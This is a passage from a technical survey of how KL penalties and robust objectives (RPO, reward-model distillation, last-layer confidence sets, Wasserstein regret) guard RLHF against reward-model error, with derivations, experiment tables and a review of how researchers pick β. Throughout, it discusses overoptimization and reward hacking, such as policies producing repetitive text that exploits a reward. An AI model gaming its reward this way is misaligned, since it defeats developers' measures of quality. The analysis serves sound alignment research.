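The first term is the supervised fine-tuning loss on responses from the baseline, and the second is the DPO loss. The cancellation works only because the objective subtracted a baseline, and the choice of baseline determines which responses the model learns to imitate. Liu and colleagues used the preferred responses in the dataset as the baseline and called the method regularized preference optimization (RPO).

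Liu and colleagues illustrate the effect with three responses, a, b and c, and a single comparison in which a beats b. The DPO loss is lowest when b has probability zero, however much probability a has, so a trained policy may give half its probability to c, which no labeler saw. The supervised term rewards a higher probability for a, so the best policy under the combined loss always produces a. They point out that raising β in DPO would not have this effect, because β changes how heavily each comparison counts in the gradient, whereas the supervised term changes the gradient's direction.

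The theorem about the max-min policy assumes that the true reward belongs to the class of rewards considered. With β = 1/√n and η also proportional to 1/√n, the policy's shortfall relative to a target policy shrinks as 1/√n. The shortfall also depends on how well the data cover the target policy, and its constant factor grows as exp(2R), where R is the range of the reward.

For the experiments, they repeated the training of two public chat models of about seven billion parameters, Zephyr-beta and Zephyr-gemma, with and without the supervised term. GPT-4 compared the responses to 150 held-out prompts and also judged two public benchmarks. MT-Bench is a set of multi-turn questions scored from 1 to 10, and AlpacaEval 2.0 measures how often a model's answers beat GPT-4's, here with a correction for length:

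| Model series | RPO's win rate over DPO (%) | MT-Bench, DPO | MT-Bench, RPO | AlpacaEval, DPO (%) | AlpacaEval, RPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-beta | 56.0 | 7.28 | 7.38 | 21.2 | 23.3 |
| Zephyr-gemma | 54.0 | 7.69 | 7.92 | 15.4 | 15.5 |

All six comparisons favour RPO, but the differences are small. With 150 prompts, the standard error of a win rate near 50% is about four points. Liu and colleagues also found that the preferred responses kept a much higher probability under RPO than under DPO, which they read as a sign of less overoptimization. But the added loss directly raises those probabilities, so they would be higher even if the worst-case argument were wrong.

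### The convexity objection

Exchanging the maximum and the minimum is valid only under conditions that language models generally don't satisfy. Liu and colleagues assume that the class of rewards is convex, or nearly so, meaning that it contains the average of any two of its rewards. The network must then be able to represent the normalised geometric mean of any two policies it can represent. A linear model can do this, but a neural network of fixed size generally can't.

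A case with two equally likely responses shows what can go wrong. Suppose the class contains only two rewards, (1, −1) and (−1, 1), both fit the data equally well, and β = 1. If the policy moves first, its safest choice is to keep the even split, because favouring either response gives a negative average reward under one of the two rewards. If the adversary moves first, it must choose one reward, and the best policy for that reward produces the favoured response 88% of the time. Under the other reward, this policy averages −0.76. The argument holds if the class also includes the average reward, (0, 0), because the adversary would then choose it and the even split would be optimal whoever moves first.

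Huang and colleagues prove that without convexity, DPO with a supervised loss does not achieve a single-policy guarantee, the assurance that a policy can match any other policy that the data cover well. They conclude that the method is not enough to mitigate overoptimization. However, they note that when labeling continues during training, reversing the sign of the supervised term makes the method optimistic, and earlier work proved guarantees for that version without requiring convexity.

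The objection applies to the practical loss, not to the max-min problem. Liu and colleagues need convexity to show that the two have the same solution, but not to prove their guarantee for the max-min policy. A counterexample also doesn't show how often the loss fails on real models. But the objection does leave RPO without a proof, so the case for it rests on the modest gains in the table.

### Distilling a family of reward models

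*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) starts from a related weakness of DPO. If labelers compare two responses only once, the winner has won every comparison, and the best-fitting difference in score is infinite. The DPO loss then keeps pushing the loser's probability toward zero, and a larger β only slows this. When no response appears in more than one pair and the model has a separate parameter for each response, every policy that gives the losers zero probability and the winners any positive probability minimises the loss, whatever the value of β. Almost all the probability can therefore end up on responses outside the dataset.

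Their remedy brings back an explicit reward model, whose scores are finite. They train the policy so that its implicit reward reproduces the reward model's score differences, by minimising the average of

( r(y₁) − r(y₂) − β log [ π(y₁)π_ref(y₂) / (π(y₂)π_ref(y₁)) ] )²

over pairs of responses. This is distillation, in which one model learns to reproduce another's outputs. The reward model can score all the training responses in advance, so training remains nearly as simple as DPO.

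To allow for mistakes in the reward model, Fisch and colleagues replace it with a family of plausible ones and maximise the worst-case improvement over the reference policy. The algebra above shows which member the adversary picks if it moves first. With the reference policy as the baseline, the value of a reward r to the best policy is

β log Z_r − E_ref[r] = β KL(π_ref‖π_r).

The adversary therefore chooses the reward whose optimal policy stays closest to the reference policy. Training fits the policy to whichever member of the reward family it matches best, and adds a further penalty γ KL(π_ref‖π). This divergence runs in the opposite direction from the usual RLHF penalty, so it heavily penalizes dropping responses that the reference policy produces. Swapping the maximum and minimum again requires a convex family. With only the two opposite rewards from the earlier example, which is not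 a convex family, matching one of them exactly gives the 88% policy instead of the even split.

The same penalty can be added to the ordinary DPO loss, without a reward model. Fisch and colleagues show that this corresponds to pessimism over the confidence set described above, which contains every reward whose DPO loss is within some margin of the minimum. The penalized loss is also Liu and colleagues' loss with the reference policy as the baseline, because KL(π_ref‖π) is a supervised loss on the reference policy's samples plus a constant.

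Fisch and colleagues tested these methods on comparisons of Reddit summaries with a deliberate length bias. They relabeled the comparisons with an "oracle" reward model, then built training sets of 30,000 pairs in which the longer summary won between 20% and 80% of the time, compared with 61% in the relabeled data as a whole. They trained the family's five reward models on subsets with different length biases. They also tested IPO, a variant of DPO designed to prevent infinite score differences.

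When the longer summary was preferred no more than half the time, every method with distillation earned a higher oracle reward than DPO and IPO, and distilling the family of reward models generally did best. When the longer summary was preferred more than 60% of the time, distilling a single reward model did best. Adding the penalty to DPO without distillation did not improve on the distilled methods, so the finite targets mattered more than the pessimism in this test.

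The family's success also depended on knowing which error to expect. On data that favoured short summaries, the member that best matched the trained policy was often one trained to favour long ones. The researchers had deliberately varied the length bias to include that member. A family made from successive checkpoints of one reward model gave no improvement.

### A confidence set on the last layer

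A confidence set becomes much cheaper if the features of each response are fixed and only the reward model's final linear layer is uncertain. As in the Bayesian last-layer methods, let ŵ be the fitted weights and Σ their covariance matrix. Near the best fit, the Bradley-Terry loss is roughly quadratic, so the confidence set is approximately an ellipsoid:

(w − ŵ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (w − ŵ) ≤ b².

Let d be the difference between the policy's average features and the baseline's. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the lowest gain that any w in the ellipsoid can give the policy is

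ŵᵀd − b·√(dᵀΣd).

The developer can calculate this without searching over reward models or training several of them. Adversarial policy optimisation (Zhang et al., 2024) uses this kind of lightweight uncertainty estimate, computed from the reward model's last-layer features.

The penalty is milder than one that lowers each response's score separately. Suppose half of a policy's responses differ from the baseline in one poorly measured direction and the other half differ by the same amount in the opposite direction. A separate penalty would lower every score. Here the differences cancel in d and add nothing to the penalty, because no single set of weights can make both halves worse than they appear. The linear class is also convex, so Huang and colleagues' objection does not apply to the reward class. But, as with the Bayesian methods, the set does not allow for errors in the features.

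### Worst-case value and worst-case regret

A different approach draws a region of fixed size around the proxy's scores and asks what the adversary should attack. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, allow the true reward to vary between users, so the adversary chooses a probability distribution over rewards. The Wasserstein distance measures how far one distribution lies from another by the least average movement needed to turn the first into the second. A policy's expected reward depends only on the mean of the distribution, and the set therefore reduces to a simple condition on mean scores. In the version they implement, the mean scores s of all possible responses to a prompt must satisfy

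Σ_i |s_i − r̂_i| ≤ δ.

The adversary thus has a total of δ points to spend on each prompt. If it wants to lower the policy's reward, it spends them all on the response that the policy produces most often. The worst-case value is

E_π[r̂] − δ·max_i π_i.

This penalty encourages the policy to spread its probability across responses, regardless of which ones the proxy favours. Wang and colleagues consider it too pessimistic and instead use regret, the gap between the best policy's reward and the trained policy's reward under the chosen scores. Adding a constant to every score does not change regret, so regret serves the same purpose as a baseline, except that the comparison policy changes with the reward.

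To maximise regret, the adversary raises one score instead of lowering one. Raising response i by δ raises the reward of always producing i by δ, while the trained policy gains only δπ_i. The worst-case regret is therefore

max_i { r̂_i + δ(1 − π_i) } − E_π[r̂].

The adversary targets the response with the highest r̂_i − δπ_i, which has a high score but too little probability.

The policy that minimises this regret has a "water-filling" form. Every response except the highest-scoring one receives probability (r̂_i − t)/δ if its score r̂_i exceeds a threshold t, and zero otherwise. The highest-scoring response receives the remaining probability. As δ grows, the threshold falls and more responses receive some probability. In the three-response example, the policy produces only C while δ is at most 2, sometimes produces B once δ exceeds 2, and sometimes produces A as well once δ exceeds 5. For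 very large δ, the policy approaches a uniform distribution.

The actual error in the example is an overrating of C by 6 points, so δ = 6 is just large enough for the set to contain the true reward. The three ways of using the proxy then give:

| Policy | A | B | C | Mean proxy reward | Mean true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3.00 | −3.00 |
| Worst-case value | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 1.33 | −0.67 |
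| Worst-case regret | 0.111 | 0.278 | 0.611 | 2.11 | −1.56 |

If the proxy's scores were correct, the regret policy would earn 2.11 and the value policy 1.33. Wang and colleagues prove that whenever the proxy ranks responses correctly, even if its scores are badly scaled, minimising worst-case regret earns at least as much true reward as maximising worst-case value. In the example, the proxy ranks the worst response first, and the value policy earns more than the regret policy. Both do worse than the reference policy, which earns 0.26, because neither objective accounts for how rarely the reference policy produces C. The KL-penalised policy at β = 1 gives C a probability of 0.119 and earns 0.11.

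### Turning regret into a training signal

A training algorithm cannot list every possible response, so Wang and colleagues add a bonus to the rewards within each group of responses that GRPO samples. The exact version gives the bonus of δ to the response the adversary would target. Their preferred version spreads it over the group with weights that increase smoothly with r̂_i − δπ_i. The extra computation is negligible because sampling already provides the probabilities.

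The bonus has almost the opposite effect of a KL penalty. At the reference policy with δ = 6, the adversary in the example targets C, and the bonus raises C's effective score from 3 to 9. A KL penalty changes no scores at that point, and lowers C's score once C becomes more common. Regret robustness first strengthens the push toward responses that the proxy favours, and restrains the policy only when it has concentrated on a few of them. This makes sense if the main risk is missing a good response, but it increases the danger if high scores on rare responses are often mistakes.

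In the experiments, a model with half a billion parameters, Qwen 2.5 0.5B Instruct, learned to answer dialogue prompts. A separate reward model provided the gold score. The proxy was a smaller reward model, fine-tuned on 20,000 pairs labeled by the gold model, and it agreed with the gold model on 85.7% of held-out pairs. The highest gold score during training, measured as improvement over the starting policy and averaged over five runs, was:

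| Method | Peak gold reward | KL at the peak (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Regret, spread bonus and growing budget | 1.43 | 32.5 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 38.8 |
| PPO | 1.20 | 27.2 |
| Regret, bonus to one response | 1.17 | 29.1 |
| Ensemble, variance-penalised mean | 1.00 | 36.2 |
| Ensemble, mean | 0.94 | 33.3 |
| Worst-case value | 0.79 | 33.3 |

Both versions of regret robustness beat worst-case value by a wide margin, which supports the claim that optimizing worst-case value is too cautious here. The evidence that regret robustness beats ordinary training is weaker. Giving the whole bonus to one sampled response did worse than plain GRPO, so the advantage depends on the refinements to the method. Wang and colleagues also used the gold model to estimate an initial budget and tune the other settings, which developers cannot do when they cannot observe the true reward. The low ensemble scores are hard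 to compare with earlier results because the five members were small models of different kinds, not copies of the proxy.

The benefit also varied with the quality of the proxy. All the methods performed similarly with a larger proxy that agreed with the gold model on 95.2% of pairs, but they differed more with an untuned proxy that agreed on 73.6%, where overoptimization was also more severe.

The KL penalty coefficient β was zero for every method in these runs, including PPO and GRPO, and the researchers measured divergence only to plot the results and set the budget. The experiment therefore cannot show whether regret robustness does better than a KL penalty with a well-chosen β.

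### Does a KL penalty leave the wrong reward in place?

Wang and colleagues nevertheless argue against relying on the penalty. A KL penalty is equivalent to maximising the proxy within a limited distance of the reference policy. If the proxy is wrong, they say, the developer is still maximising the wrong thing, only in a smaller region. They call the penalty a last-resort hedge that limits the damage, and prefer to correct the reward itself.

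The duality weakens the distinction between restricting the policy and changing the reward. In the corresponding game, the worst-case reward is the proxy reward minus each response's log-ratio penalty, so both describe the same optimisation. The same is true of the Wasserstein methods, where one can describe the term δ·max_i π_i as a pessimistic change to the reward or as a penalty on concentrated policies.

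The regret bonus also doesn't bring the proxy closer to the true reward. It depends on the proxy's scores, the policy's probabilities and δ, none of which identifies the wrong scores. The pilot comparison with the gold model provides evidence about the total size of the error, but not about which scores are wrong. In the version with a growing budget, δ increases with the KL divergence from the reference policy. Wang and colleagues justify this with an inequality that bounds the average size of the error by the divergence plus a term that doesn't depend on the trained policy. Apart from its use of absolute errors, this is the same inequality that supports the KL penalty.

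A narrower version of the complaint is still valid, because the KL penalty does not take the preference data into account. A confidence set shows what a developer could gain by using those data. If labelers have compared a rare type of response thousands of times, a developer has good reason to trust its score, but the KL penalty for moving toward it is as large as if labelers had never compared it.

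According to Wang and colleagues, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue that a KL penalty can exclude excellent policies far from the reference policy, and their pessimistic reward fine-tuning trains the reward model itself to be pessimistic. The derivation of RPO suggests a reason for caution about dropping the penalty altogether. In the case with two opposite rewards and their average, the most pessimistic reward is zero for both responses. Every policy is then optimal without a penalty, even one that always produces the same response and loses a point if the true reward is the one that disfavors that response. Adding a KL penalty makes the even split the only optimum, and Liu and colleagues rely on this uniqueness to recover the max-min policy from the worst-case reward.

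The sets differ in how they use evidence, what they cost and what they take for granted:

| Method | What defines the set | Extra computation | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | The reference policy and β | Scoring responses under the reference policy | Large errors occur mainly on responses the reference policy rarely produces |
| Confidence set | Fit to the comparisons | A search over rewards for each policy | The true reward is in the class and explains the labels |
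| DPO plus supervised loss | Fit to the comparisons, weighted by η | One extra loss term | As for the confidence set, and the class is convex |
| Distillation from a family | The reward models the developer trains | Several reward models, each run once over the data | Some member avoids the important errors |
| Last-layer confidence set | Fit to the comparisons, with fixed features | One matrix and a quadratic penalty | The features distinguish good responses from bad ones |
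| Wasserstein set | A budget δ around the proxy's scores | A bonus for each sampled response | Errors on each prompt total at most δ |

The assumption behind the confidence set fails when labelers make consistent mistakes. In experiments by Ziegler and colleagues, labelers who preferred copied sentences gave strong evidence for the wrong reward. More comparisons of that kind shrink the confidence set around the wrong reward until it excludes the true one, and the policy is no longer guaranteed to do at least as well as the baseline. The KL penalty's perturbation set does not shrink as labels accumulate, so the penalty still limits how far a policy can move toward copied sentences, though only weakly if the reference policy already copies often.

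## How developers choose the coefficient

If the KL penalty is a hedge against reward-model error, β should depend on how large the errors are and which responses they affect. The guarantee on true reward gives one way to calculate β on this basis, and several papers offer others. Researchers who publish their settings usually try several coefficients instead, or adjust β during training to hold the policy at a chosen divergence.

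### What the guarantee would prescribe

For the optimal policy π_β, the guaranteed true reward is β log Z − β log E_ref[exp(Δ/β)]. The expansion that follows is a derivation from this bound, not a published result. When β is large, each term is close to a mean plus a variance term:

β log Z ≈ E_ref[r̂] + Var(r̂)/(2β)

β log E_ref[exp(Δ/β)] ≈ E_ref[Δ] + Var(Δ)/(2β),

with both variances taken over the reference policy's responses. Since r\* = r̂ − Δ, subtracting the second line from the first gives a guaranteed improvement over the reference policy of about

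(Var(r̂) − Var(Δ))/(2β).

The guarantee therefore implies a gain from light training only if the scores vary more than the errors do. Equivalently, the covariance of r̂ and r\* must exceed half the variance of r\*. Roughly, a response that is one point better must score more than half a point higher on average.

The three-response example fails this test. Var(r̂) is 0.278 and Var(Δ) is 0.356, and a response that is one point better scores only 0.37 points higher on average. The guarantee is then below the reference policy's 0.26 for large β, and in fact it stays below 0.26 for every β. With t = 1/β, this amounts to the inequality

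0.70 + 0.29e^t + 0.01e^(3t) < e^(0.26t)·(0.99 + 0.01e^(6t)).

When both sides are expanded as power series in t, the first two coefficients are equal and every later one is larger on the right. A developer who relied on the guarantee would not train at all and would miss a small gain, since the true reward peaks at about 0.286 near β = 2.7.

The guarantee gives a usable β when the reward model's error is smaller. Suppose the reward model overrates C by four points instead of six, so that C's true reward is −1 and the reference policy's mean true reward is 0.28. Var(Δ) falls to 0.158, and the guarantee now has a maximum of 0.290 near β = 3.6. The policy trained at that β earns a true reward of 0.325. True reward is highest at a β of about 1.35, where the policy earns 0.368, so maximizing the guarantee gives a penalty more than twice as strong as the best one.

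An intermediate β is best here because a few responses have large errors. If r̂ and Δ are normally distributed under the reference policy, the expansion is exact at every β. The guaranteed improvement then either grows without limit as β falls, in which case the best choice is to use no penalty, or is negative for every β, in which case the best choice is not to train.

A more accurate rule is available to a developer who can measure true reward on the trained policy's own responses. Differentiating an average under the tilted reference policy gives

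d E_π[r\*] / d(1/β) = Cov_π(r̂, r\*), with π = π_β.

Weakening the penalty raises the true reward as long as the better responses among those the policy currently produces still tend to score higher. The developer should stop when the covariance between the true reward and the reward model's score falls to zero, which happens near β = 2.7 in the original example. This point is a local peak and may not be the highest, because the covariance could turn positive again at a smaller β. Finding it requires new human ratings, or another independent measure of the true reward, at each β the developer considers.

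### Prescriptions based on statistical error

For the chi-squared penalty, Huang and colleagues tie β to the amount of preference data. If the developer does not know how well the data cover the best policy, they recommend a β proportional to

e^(2R)·√(log(|Π|/δ)/n),

where R is the range of the true reward, |Π| is the number of policies under consideration, δ is the allowed probability of failure and n is the number of comparisons. Not knowing the coverage has a price, because the shortfall relative to a target policy then grows with its coverage coefficient instead of the coefficient's square root. For a target with a coefficient of 100, the bound is ten times worse.

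The formula's rate is more useful than its value, because the factor e^(2R) is about 22,000 when R is 5, far too large to suggest a practical coefficient. The theory also barely restricts the weight of the KL term in χPO. Huang and colleagues show that multiplying this term by any positive number up to one leaves the guarantee unchanged.

The correlation approach of Laidlaw and colleagues gives a formula for the coefficient of a penalty on the square root of the chi-squared divergence, λ = σ̂√(1 − r²), where r is the proxy's correlation with the true reward. In their experiments they still tried a range of values, from σ̂ down to σ̂/100, and down to σ̂/10,000 for RLHF. Even σ̂/100 would match the formula only if r were 0.99995. They tested a still wider range for the KL penalty because, they said, it is less clear from theory how to set that coefficient.

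*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* derives a different coefficient by training against the worst reward that has correlation r with the proxy. With the proxy scaled to a standard deviation of one, the coefficient is √(1 − r²)/r, whereas Laidlaw and colleagues use √(1 − r²). The penalty it multiplies is slightly smaller too, because the derivation subtracts the squared proxy gain from the chi-squared divergence. In the three-response example, where r = 0.40, the new coefficient is 2.3 and Laidlaw and colleagues' is 0.92. The difference is largest for poor proxies, because the new coefficient grows without limit as r approaches zero, while theirs approaches one. The paper treats r as a hyperparameter that trades robustness against fidelity to the proxy, so the developer still has to choose it.

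Methods that measure reward uncertainty tend to use it in a separate term rather than to set β. Hahami and colleagues take β as given and use it to set the weight on the variance of a response's reward. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) trains a reward model that returns a distribution for each response. During reinforcement learning, it estimates uncertainty by comparing each new distribution with those stored from recent responses, then subtracts that estimate, weighted by λ, from the reward. The KL coefficient remains a separate hyperparameter.

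Two methods vary the penalty within a single run. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) chooses a separate β for each comparison, which requires an estimate of what the model would look like if it had trained with a slightly different coefficient. The closed form supplies one. The optimal policy for β/λ is proportional to

π_ref(y)·[π_β(y)/π_ref(y)]^λ,

so, applying this token by token, the method can mix the logits (the unnormalised log-probabilities) of the current model and the reference model. DPO computes both anyway, so the estimate adds no extra model evaluations.

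*Ignore the KL Penalty!* (2025) multiplies each token's penalty by a power of the pre-trained model's estimated certainty at that token. This lets the policy explore more freely where the pre-trained model was unsure, and it performed better than the standard penalty in the paper's experiments. But it also shrinks the set of reward perturbations the penalty protects against at uncertain tokens, whether or not the reward model is reliable there. The scheme does not handle overconfidence in the pre-trained model, a limitation stated in the paper.

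### Published coefficients and how researchers chose them

Fixing the divergence instead of the coefficient is one of the oldest approaches. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds could end at quite different KL divergences, which made them hard to compare. In some experiments they therefore adjusted β during training to reach a target. At each step, their controller computes the relative error

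e_t = clip( (KL_t − KL_target)/KL_target, −0.2, 0.2 )

and changes β by a percentage proportional to it. If the divergence is 10% above the target, β rises a little, and if it is 10% below, β falls. The clipping prevents one unusual batch from changing β sharply.

A target divergence has an advantage over a fixed coefficient, because multiplying every reward by ten does not change which policy is best at a given divergence. The controller settles on a β ten times as large. In the adversarial game, however, the perturbation set grows and shrinks during training in response to the policy's movement. When the policy stays close to the reference model, the β that produces a divergence of d is about √(Var(r̂)/(2d)). The controller therefore responds to the spread of the scores, and accurate and wrong scores with the same spread would lead to the same coefficient.

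Adaptive control can also disrupt training. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023), which proposes an alternative to PPO, ran PPO with an adaptive coefficient that started at 0.05. The reward began to fall partway through training because the policy had moved far from the reference and the penalty came to outweigh the reward. PPO without adaptive control reached a higher reward at a much higher divergence. The reward model used in training also measured these results, so the comparison shows that the controller interfered with optimisation but doesn't show whether it made the responses worse.

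*Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024) comes closest to choosing a coefficient because of reward error. The researchers trained a model to write in several styles at once, with style classifiers as the reward. They searched for an initial coefficient between 0.2 and 0.4 and let a controller adjust it during training. They discarded any run that finished with a KL divergence above 20 because, in their experience, larger divergences went with repetitive text that exploited the reward. This threshold is empirical and not derived from a bound. In principle, a policy at 20 nats could give the same response every time, even one that the reference policy gives about once in 485 million samples.

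Ono and colleagues also varied β in an experiment with Pythia 1B. Larger values kept the policy closer to the reference but limited its exploration, and their method reached a higher peak gold reward than the KL penalty did at any coefficient they tried. They describe the KL penalty as controlling how far the policy moves and their method as controlling the direction.

Developers of the leading closed models publish little about their coefficients, so most of the public record comes from academic experiments and open models. The table includes runs without a penalty, among them those of the open models GLM-4.5 and Olmo as Ackermann and colleagues describe them:

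| Work | Coefficient | Source of reward | How chosen | Reason or criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | Adjusted during some runs | Model trained on human comparisons | Controller with a target KL | Equal β gave unequal divergences |
| *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* | 0.05 at the start, for PPO | Reward model | Adaptive controller | Comparison of KL control in two algorithms |
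| *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* | 0.2–0.4 at the start | Style classifiers | Search, then adaptive control | Runs above 20 nats tended to exploit the reward |
| Coste and colleagues | 0.2 for one reward model, 0.01 for ensembles | Reward models labelled by a gold model | Comparison of several values | Overoptimization stopped |
| Laidlaw and colleagues | Best of a wide range | Small reward model | Sweep scored by a larger reward model | No clear theoretical value for KL |
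| Ackermann and colleagues, mathematics | 0.05 | Program or language-model judge | Not tuned | Baseline for another method |
| Wang and colleagues | 0 | Reward model | Replaced by a budget for reward changes | Correct the reward instead of restricting the policy |
| GLM-4.5 and Olmo | No penalty | Rules | Dropped | Slower training and doubtful benefit |

The twentyfold difference that Coste and colleagues found is the clearest sign that β should depend on the quality of the reward. However, they found it by testing coefficients, not by calculating one from the ensemble's errors.

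### Dropping the penalty for rule-based rewards

Ackermann and colleagues say some recent projects have dropped the penalty for tasks with rule-based rewards, where a program checks the answer, because the penalty slows training and may not improve performance. The penalty also requires the reference model to score every response, which takes memory and computation.

The robustness argument supports the same choice when the program is right. If Δ is zero everywhere, the correction in the guarantee vanishes, and the guaranteed reward only rises as β falls. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on training image generators, gives a weaker condition. It notes that reward hacking arises when the proxy ranks a worse sample above a better one, and that a proxy does no harm for a pair it ranks correctly. The derivative above extends this to all the responses to a prompt. If r̂ ranks every response correctly,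 even with scores that are far off in size, its covariance with r\* is never negative under any policy, and weakening the penalty never lowers the true reward of the optimal policy.

When a checker gives one point for a correct answer, a small KL coefficient barely restricts the optimal policy, as in the GSM8K experiments. Removing such a penalty therefore mainly makes training faster and cheaper.

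A program that checks only final answers can still give full marks to a correct answer reached by faulty reasoning, and it may reject a correct answer in an unexpected format. Ackermann and colleagues also warn that dropping the penalty risks reward hacking when a reward model or a language-model judge supplies the score. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports that, with an ordinary reward model, PPO achieved a 40.2% win rate at a divergence of 9.2 with the penalty, but 7.2% at 192.6 without it. The paper argues that the penalty becomes unnecessary once the reward model has been fine-tuned to be pessimistic. This fine-tuning moves the protection against error from the policy's objective to the reward.

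### Why the same β can mean different things

A coefficient of 0.05 in one paper may be a much stronger penalty than 0.05 in another, most obviously because the reward scales differ. Multiplying every reward by ten while keeping β fixed has the same effect on the optimal policy as dividing β by ten. With a Bradley-Terry reward model, the scale depends on how consistently labelers choose, so the same β is a weaker penalty on a task where people agree more. Dividing scores by their standard deviation, as standard GRPO does, changes the scale again.

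The guarantee depends on the scale too. Doubling both β and the proxy scores leaves the trained policy unchanged but changes the measured errors, because Δ is the difference between the proxy and a true reward on a fixed scale. In the three-response example at β = 10, doubling raises the guaranteed reward from 0.252 to 0.262, which is above the reference policy's 0.26, while the actual reward stays at 0.271. To set β from the guarantee, a developer would first have to decide how many points of proxy reward equal one point of true quality.

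The suitable coefficient depends on response length because the divergence adds up over tokens. With an average drift of 0.02 nats per token and β = 0.05, the penalty is 0.2 points for a response of 200 tokens and 10 points for one of 10,000, while the reward for a correct answer may be only one point. Some of that drift may be unrelated to quality. A coefficient that suits summaries can therefore overwhelm the reward when a model writes a long chain of reasoning. If an implementation averages the log-ratios over tokens instead of adding them, β = 0.1 on a 200-token response is equivalent to β = 0.0005 applied to the sum.

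The effect of β can also depend on where the algorithm applies the penalty. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, spreads the penalty over the tokens' rewards, as is usual, while *Ignore the KL Penalty!* writes it as a separate term in the loss. Both can represent the same objective, but later processing may treat them differently. Suppose an algorithm divides rewards by a standard deviation of 0.1. This also divides a penalty inside the reward, so β keeps its meaning, but it leaves a penalty in the loss unchanged, so a nominal β of 0.05 acts like 0.005 on the original scale.

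### Sampled estimates and clipped log-ratios

The duality uses the exact KL divergence, which training has to estimate from samples. For a response drawn from the current policy, the log-ratio ℓ = log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] is an unbiased but noisy estimate of the divergence. In the three-response example at β = 1, its mean is 0.30 and its standard deviation is 0.93, so an average over 100 responses still has a standard error of 0.09.

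An unbiased estimate of the divergence can still give a biased gradient. Changing the policy changes both the log-ratio of each response and how often the policy produces it. When the log-ratio is part of the reward, the policy-gradient formula accounts for the change in frequency. If a developer puts the sampled log-ratio in the loss and differentiates it with the samples held fixed, the gradient for each response is ∇log π(y|x). This gradient averages to zero over fresh samples from the policy, because the probabilities always sum to one, so the penalty has no average effect at any β.

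Another estimator uses the inverse ratio ρ = π_ref(y|x)/π(y|x) and computes

ρ − 1 − log ρ.

This estimator is never negative, and it has the same mean as the log-ratio because ρ averages one. Differentiating it with the samples held fixed gives (1 − ρ)∇log π(y|x), whose average is the gradient of KL(π_ref‖π), the divergence in the opposite direction. If each response in the example were a single token, training with this loss at β = 1 would push the policy toward producing C with probability 0.62 instead of 0.12. The logged divergence would look correct even though training was optimizing a different objective. Tang and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis by Shah and colleagues that found biased gradients in several common estimators.

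Clipping the log-ratios ℓ also changes the objective, and more samples do not reduce the resulting error. Tang and colleagues bound this error by β times the average amount that clipping removes from |ℓ|. Clipping lowers the penalty on responses whose log-ratio exceeds the threshold τ, so the clipped objective can overstate the true reward that the theorem guarantees. To restore the bound, a developer would have to subtract β times the average excess of ℓ over τ.

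In return, clipping limits the sampling error, which for rewards between 0 and 1 is proportional to 1 + 2βτ in Tang and colleagues' bound. At τ = 5, this factor is 1.5 when β is 0.05 and 6 when β is 0.5, so a strong penalty makes the objective harder to measure. They balance the two errors with a rule for τ. With n prompts, K responses to each, and an allowed failure probability of δ, the best threshold clips a fraction 2α of the log-ratios, where

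α = √(log(4/δ)/(2n)) + √(log(4/δ)/(2nK)).

With 1,000 prompts, four responses each and δ = 0.05, a developer would clip the largest 14% of the log-ratios in absolute value. With 100,000 prompts, the figure is 1.4%. With one response to each of 35 prompts, 2α exceeds one and the rule sets τ to zero, which removes the penalty. The rule minimises a bound on the error in estimating the objective from a finite sample, so the τ it gives may offer little protection against a rare response that the reward model overrates.

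### Robustness, validation or cost

None of the researchers in the table calculated β from a set of plausible reward errors. They usually chose it through a sweep, a target divergence or an untuned default. Robustness is a common reason for having a penalty at all, as in the InstructGPT paper, and the 20-nat cutoff in the style experiments was a response to visible reward hacking. Tang and colleagues also list stability, alongside limiting distribution shift, as a purpose of KL regularisation. Projects that dropped the penalty cited training speed and performance. This record provides little information about production models, whose developers may have unpublished methods.

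Choosing β by validation is not necessarily worse than deriving it from the guarantee. A sweep scored by an independent measure of quality is a search for the point where the covariance between proxy and true reward reaches zero. The scores also reflect errors outside the perturbation set and training that stops short of the optimum. The measure must be independent of the proxy because, under the optimal policy, the mean proxy reward rises at the rate Var_π(r̂) as 1/β increases. A sweep scored by the proxy itself would therefore always select the weakest penalty.
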